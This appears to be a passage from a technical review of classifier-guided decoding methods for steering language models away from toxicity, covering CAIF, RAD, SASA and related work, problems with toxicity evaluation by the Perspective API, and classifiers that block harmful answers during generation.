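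| Method | Perspective API, 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | Offensive-tweet classifier, 2022 (Sitdikov and colleagues) | Perspective API, 2023 (Deng and Raffel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 52.0% | 43.1% | 25.7% |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 7.5% | 2.1% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which gives some support to the rankings, but the sizes of the differences vary. DExperts reduces the toxicity probability by a factor of 4 in the first column and 12 in the last. Comparing CAIF's 3.3% from 2022 with DExperts' 2.1% from 2023 would suggest that DExperts is less toxic, although CAIF had the lower figure when the same classifier scored both.

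The Perspective API's scores changed because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, kept retraining the underlying model, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts. The number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the original scores were plainly wrong. The opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" scored 0.84 in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023, and a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Such prompts also make comparisons by prompt toxicity less reliable, because their original scores put them in the most toxic group.

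Retraining is especially misleading when researchers score their own method with the current version and copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. If the API has become more lenient, the new method looks better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues found this problem with UDDIA, a 2022 detoxification method whose baseline scores came from the DExperts paper. When they rescored the same UDDIA texts months after publication, the average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. On HELM, a public benchmark, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd out of 37 for its share of toxic texts. Sitdikov and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every method with one downloadable classifier.

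Using one classifier makes a comparison consistent, but the classifier can still be wrong. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran four classifiers from safety benchmarks on the same model outputs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On RealToxicityPrompts, the Perspective API and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier agreed most, at only 0.33, and every other pair was below 0.08. Two of the four classifiers were built to detect refusals or compliance with harmful requests, so their low agreement with the toxicity classifiers is unsurprising. The 0.33 is more worrying for a result like CAIF's, which rests on a single classifier's scores, because both classifiers in that pair are meant to detect toxicity.

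Shared training data can also make a method look better than it is. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the API, and criticizes researchers for using it both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. It names DExperts as an example. The DExperts experts learned from human labels, but Jigsaw supplied those labels, so there was still an overlap with the API, though a less direct one. CAIF's guiding classifier belongs to Detoxify, a family of models also trained on Jigsaw's data. For both methods, the offensive-tweet classifier was therefore a more independent check than the Perspective API would have been. But the tweet classifier may still share some of the guiding classifier's errors, such as treating harmless words as signs of abuse, and CAIF would then get credit for avoiding those words.

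Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the Perspective measurements. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts, but researchers can't use the archive to score the output of a new steering method.

Large language models are the likely replacement, but they have biases too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared their labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. If a model like that scored the outputs, a steering method could lower its measured toxicity just by using "you" less often.

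## What later research kept and changed, 2023 to 2026

### Storing work on the prefix

Deng and Raffel's Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) keeps CAIF's central step of reweighting the most likely next tokens with a second model's scores. They cite CAIF as one of several weighted-decoding methods but leave it out of their experiments.

Later research changed the scoring model. CAIF's guiding classifiers are BERT-type networks, in which each token's internal representation depends on the tokens both before and after it. Adding a token changes every representation, so the classifier has to reprocess the whole text for each candidate. RAD uses a one-directional network, in which each representation depends only on earlier tokens, so the program can store its computations for the prefix and process only the new candidate. With k candidates at each of m steps, the number of tokens the scoring model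 processes is proportional to km instead of km². For a 100-token text with 100 candidates per step, that is about 10,000 tokens instead of 505,000. The stored computations take up memory on the graphics processor, which limits how many texts it can generate at once.

To get this saving, Deng and Raffel trained their own model instead of using a ready-made classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict a comment's toxicity rating from each of its prefixes, with more weight on longer prefixes. The training data was two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

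RAD also uses a different weighting rule:

p(w | s, a) ∝ p(w | s) · exp(β · ρ)

Here ρ is the reward, a score from 0 to 1 for the text including the candidate, and β sets the strength of the guidance. RAD therefore responds to the difference between two candidates' scores, while CAIF responds to their ratio. If the reward is one minus the toxicity, and two nearly harmless tokens have toxicities of 0.02 and 0.01, RAD with β = 100 favours the less toxic token by a factor of 2.7, and CAIF with a guidance weight of −5 favours it by a factor of 32. With the same settings and toxicities of 0.99 and 0.95, RAD favours the less toxic token by a factor of 55 and CAIF by only 1.2. In theory, RAD should be less affected by small differences between harmless words and better at recovering once a text has turned toxic.

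On GPT-2 Large with k = 20 and β = 100, RAD produced a toxic continuation for 0.5% of prompts, with a perplexity of 13.7. This rate is not comparable to CAIF's 3.3% because a different classifier scored CAIF's output. The two papers' perplexities are also on different scales.

Deng and Raffel concluded that RAD matches methods that retrain the language model. PPO and Quark, two reinforcement-learning methods, had toxicity probabilities of 4.4% and 3.5%, but those figures came from a 2022 paper and an older version of the Perspective API, so they may look worse than they should. The sentiment test doesn't have that problem. On negative prompts, RAD made 43.9% of continuations positive at a perplexity of 16.7, compared with 43.1% at 15.2 for PPO and 46.6% at 14.5 for Quark. Both PPO and Quark had the advantage of training against the classifier that did the scoring. RAD seems roughly level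 with them on sentiment control and slightly less fluent.

RAD adds relatively less computation as the language model grows, because its scoring model stays small. It multiplies the computation per token by 3.4 on GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 on LLaMA 65B. However, its control over LLaMA 65B was weaker. With β = 100, it reduced the toxicity probability from 21.5% to 8.1%. Reducing it to 1.9% required β = 500 and raised perplexity from 10.4 to 28.6.

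Deng and Raffel suspected a mismatch in vocabularies. GPT-2 Small, their scoring model, splits text into the same tokens as GPT-2 Large but different tokens from LLaMA, which could distort its scores for half-written text. They recommended a scoring model from the same family as the language model. If they are right, CAIF's freedom to use any classifier can lead to distorted scores, although CAIF steered GPT-2 well with BERT-type classifiers that had the same kind of mismatch.

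### Scores for unfinished text

Yang and Klein had trained FUDGE on text fragments because a classifier that knows only whole texts may misjudge unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, gave this worry a precise form. They studied reward models that learn from human preferences. For each prompt, the training data contains a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training minimizes

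−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss contains only complete answers. Their theorem follows from this: a model can reach the minimum while giving any scores whatever to unfinished answers.

In the extreme case, the reward model scores finished answers correctly but gives every unfinished answer a reward of zero. All candidates then get the same bonus at every step but the last, so the program samples from the unsteered language model until the final token.

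The remedy is to apply the same loss to prefixes, assuming that the opening of a preferred answer is better than an equally long opening of a rejected one. This is false for many individual pairs, but with enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that an answer starting with the first will beat an answer starting with the second.

Rashid and colleagues compared their method, prefix training, with ARGS, an earlier method by Khanov and colleagues that uses a reward model trained on complete answers. Both methods steered GPT-2 Large as it summarized Reddit posts, and a separate reward model scored 100 summaries. The average score was −0.11 without steering. When both methods always took the top-scoring token, ARGS averaged 1.57 and prefix training averaged 2.06. Fine-tuning with PPO reached 2.41. The standard errors were about 0.2 to 0.3.

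So prefix training helped, but most of the improvement occurred without it. The theorem describes what the training loss permits, but in practice a network trained on whole texts usually generalizes to partial ones to some extent. Rashid and colleagues also group RAD with methods that train only on complete texts, which seems wrong because RAD's loss covers every prefix.

The argument partly applies to CAIF. Its classifiers learn from labelled texts instead of preference pairs, but a loss computed only on complete texts still doesn't determine how they score unfinished ones. Those scores were clearly informative in practice, since CAIF cut GPT-2's toxicity probability from 43% to 3%. But the test was probably easy, because the continuations were short, online comments are often fragments, and a classifier can usually recognize an insult as soon as it appears. Sentiment is harder to judge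 early, because a review that begins "The film was not" could be positive or negative.

A classifier trained on whole texts, even if it scores fragments sensibly, estimates whether the text so far is toxic, while FUDGE and RAD estimate how toxic the finished text will be. "People like you should all" contains no abusive word, but many of its likely endings are hostile. A model trained on prefixes can steer generation away from the phrase, whereas CAIF may allow it and then have to choose among bad continuations.

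### One pass or one per candidate

CAIF differs from GeDi and DExperts in two ways: its expert is trained to classify text instead of predicting it, and it scores each candidate separately instead of scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass. The paper's title implies that any improvement comes from using a classifier, but its experiments cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens studied the second difference separately. They built RAD-Q, a version of RAD that learns from the same toxicity ratings but scores every possible next token in a single pass.

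Separate scoring is more flexible in principle. The scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. RAD-Q represents the prefix and each token as lists of d numbers, then combines the two lists to get the score. The table therefore has a rank of at most d, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same d patterns. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. RAD does not have this limit because it passes each candidate through the whole network together with the prefix.

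The limit matters when a token's score depends heavily on what came before. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows a last name after one first name but forbids it after others, so each first name needs its own pattern. They trained RAD and RAD-Q on artificial data with 1,024 such names. RAD fitted the data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001.

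Toxicity and sentiment data were much simpler. A table of rank 256 could reproduce the toxicity ratings with a mean squared error of about 0.00003, and the scores that RAD learned also had a rank below 768. This makes sense if most words carry much the same tone wherever they appear, as "terrible" does after almost any opening to a review.

RAD-Q did about as well as RAD on both tasks, particularly when trained to reproduce RAD's scores. On negative prompts in the sentiment test it did better, with 55% positive continuations at a perplexity of 20.1, compared with 49% at 20.4 for RAD.

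RAD-Q and RAD differ more on toxicity than the summary suggests. At a perplexity of about 12.7, their average maximum toxicity was similar, at 0.160 for RAD-Q and 0.149 for RAD, but RAD-Q produced at least one toxic continuation for 1.9% of prompts, compared with 0.5% for RAD. RAD-Q also reached 0.5%, at a higher perplexity of 15.8. Separate scoring may therefore still help with the rare worst cases.

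Troshin and colleagues also compared RAD-Q with DExperts on 1,000 prompts, using top-k sampling for both. RAD-Q had the better balance of toxicity and fluency. They attributed this to RAD-Q being trained to predict ratings, while the experts in DExperts were trained to predict text. This comparison tests the claim in CAIF's title more directly than any experiment in the CAIF paper, because neither method scores candidates one by one. The result supports training an expert to classify, but it does not support using ready-made classifiers or justify the computation needed to run one on every candidate. The two methods also weight tokens differently, which could explain some of the difference in results.

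### Steering newer models

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, introduced SASA, which replaces the separate scoring network with the language model's own embedding of a text, the list of numbers it computes at the last token. They collected these embeddings for two million rated comments and used a formula, rather than gradual training, to calculate the flat boundary that best separates toxic comments from non-toxic ones. During generation, SASA measures how far onto the non-toxic side of the boundary each candidate token would put the text, and raises the probability of the safer tokens.

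Ko and colleagues noted that SASA and RAD use the same reweighting formula. They justified it on the grounds that it gives the best trade-off between a high expected score and a small departure from the language model's original distribution, with β setting the relative weight of the two.

SASA did best on prompts chosen because they reliably provoke toxic text. With Llama-2-7b, it lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.87 to 0.43, compared with 0.48 for RAD at similar perplexity. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, SASA lowered it from 0.73 to 0.23. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a model's embeddings carry more information about toxicity.

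On ordinary prompts, RAD had the better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. With GPT-2 Large and a perplexity of about 10, its average maximum toxicity was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for SASA. SASA was faster. A Llama-2-7b run took 3.1 hours with SASA, 5.6 with RAD and 2.9 without steering. But Ko and colleagues ran the comparison without storing earlier computations, which RAD was designed to do to save time.

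*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, is closer to CAIF's original method. It steers Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Detoxify, the family of ready-made classifiers that CAIF used against toxicity. Detoxify scores the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and the program lowers the probability of the toxic ones. Coroi took the approach from GeDi and FUDGE, and added a separate weight for each user and each of six categories, such as profanity, threats and identity attacks, because someone who doesn't mind swearing may still object strongly to attacks on a group.

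The weights came from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Coroi measured error as the gap between the Perspective API's scores for a generated answer and its scores for an answer the same person accepted. Three versions of the method reduced this error by 15% to 21%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the unsteered model, and perplexity rose by at most about 0.2. An accepted answer is a rough target, because PRISM's participants were rating helpfulness and may have accepted an answer despite its tone.

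The simplest version subtracts a penalty proportional to the toxicity score, and it worked best at a strength of 30,000. Most candidates from a modern chat model score close to zero, so the method has to magnify very small differences, as CAIF does with a large negative guidance weight. At that strength and a user weight of 0.03, a difference of 0.001 in one category makes the lower-scoring token about 2.5 times as likely relative to the other.

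Another version penalizes a token only if its toxicity exceeds what the user has usually accepted. It could affect only about 13% of prompts, but it reduced the error on those by 34%. Like CAIF's entropy guidance, this rule skips some steps, but it chooses them by toxicity instead of by the language model's uncertainty. It saves no computation, because the classifier has to score the candidates before the rule can be applied.

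### Stopping an answer instead of steering it

Some developers use classifiers during generation without changing any probabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system at the AI company Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological and other weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another estimates, at every token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

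Blocking takes one classification per token instead of one per candidate, and leaves harmless answers unchanged. It also suits dangerous information better than reweighting does, because a blocking system can refuse to continue, whereas CAIF has to pick one of its candidates. But a blocked user gets no usable answer, so blocking would be a poor way to deal with a rude word or a negative review.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 14% to over 95%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

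*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both computation and refusals. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, much as SASA does. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. It used about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a larger classifier on every exchange.

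Cunningham and colleagues also faced the prefix problem, but in blocking harmful text rather than steering generation. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, and only one turns harmful later. If training gives every prefix the label of its complete answer, the classifier learns to score the shared opening at 0.5. That score is a correct forecast, and a steering method could use it. But a blocking system has to detect whether anything harmful has appeared yet, and a score of 0.5 on innocent text leads to false alarms. They changed the training loss to concentrate on the tokens where the probe most strongly predicts harm. With this loss, the probe gets almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless and a large one for a confident false alarm.

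Among directions for future work, they suggest feeding classifier signals directly into sampling, which is the basic idea of weighted decoding.

### Steering through internal features

Balagansky and Gavrilov, two of the four CAIF researchers, later worked on steering by changing a model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They matched similar features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and strengthened or weakened a whole chain of them to promote or suppress a topic. When they suppressed scientific concepts in a text about theoretical physics, changing matched features in several layers worked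 better than changing only the features they had first picked out. Promoting a topic made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent. They do not cite CAIF, and they present the method as an extension of research on how features change from layer to layer.
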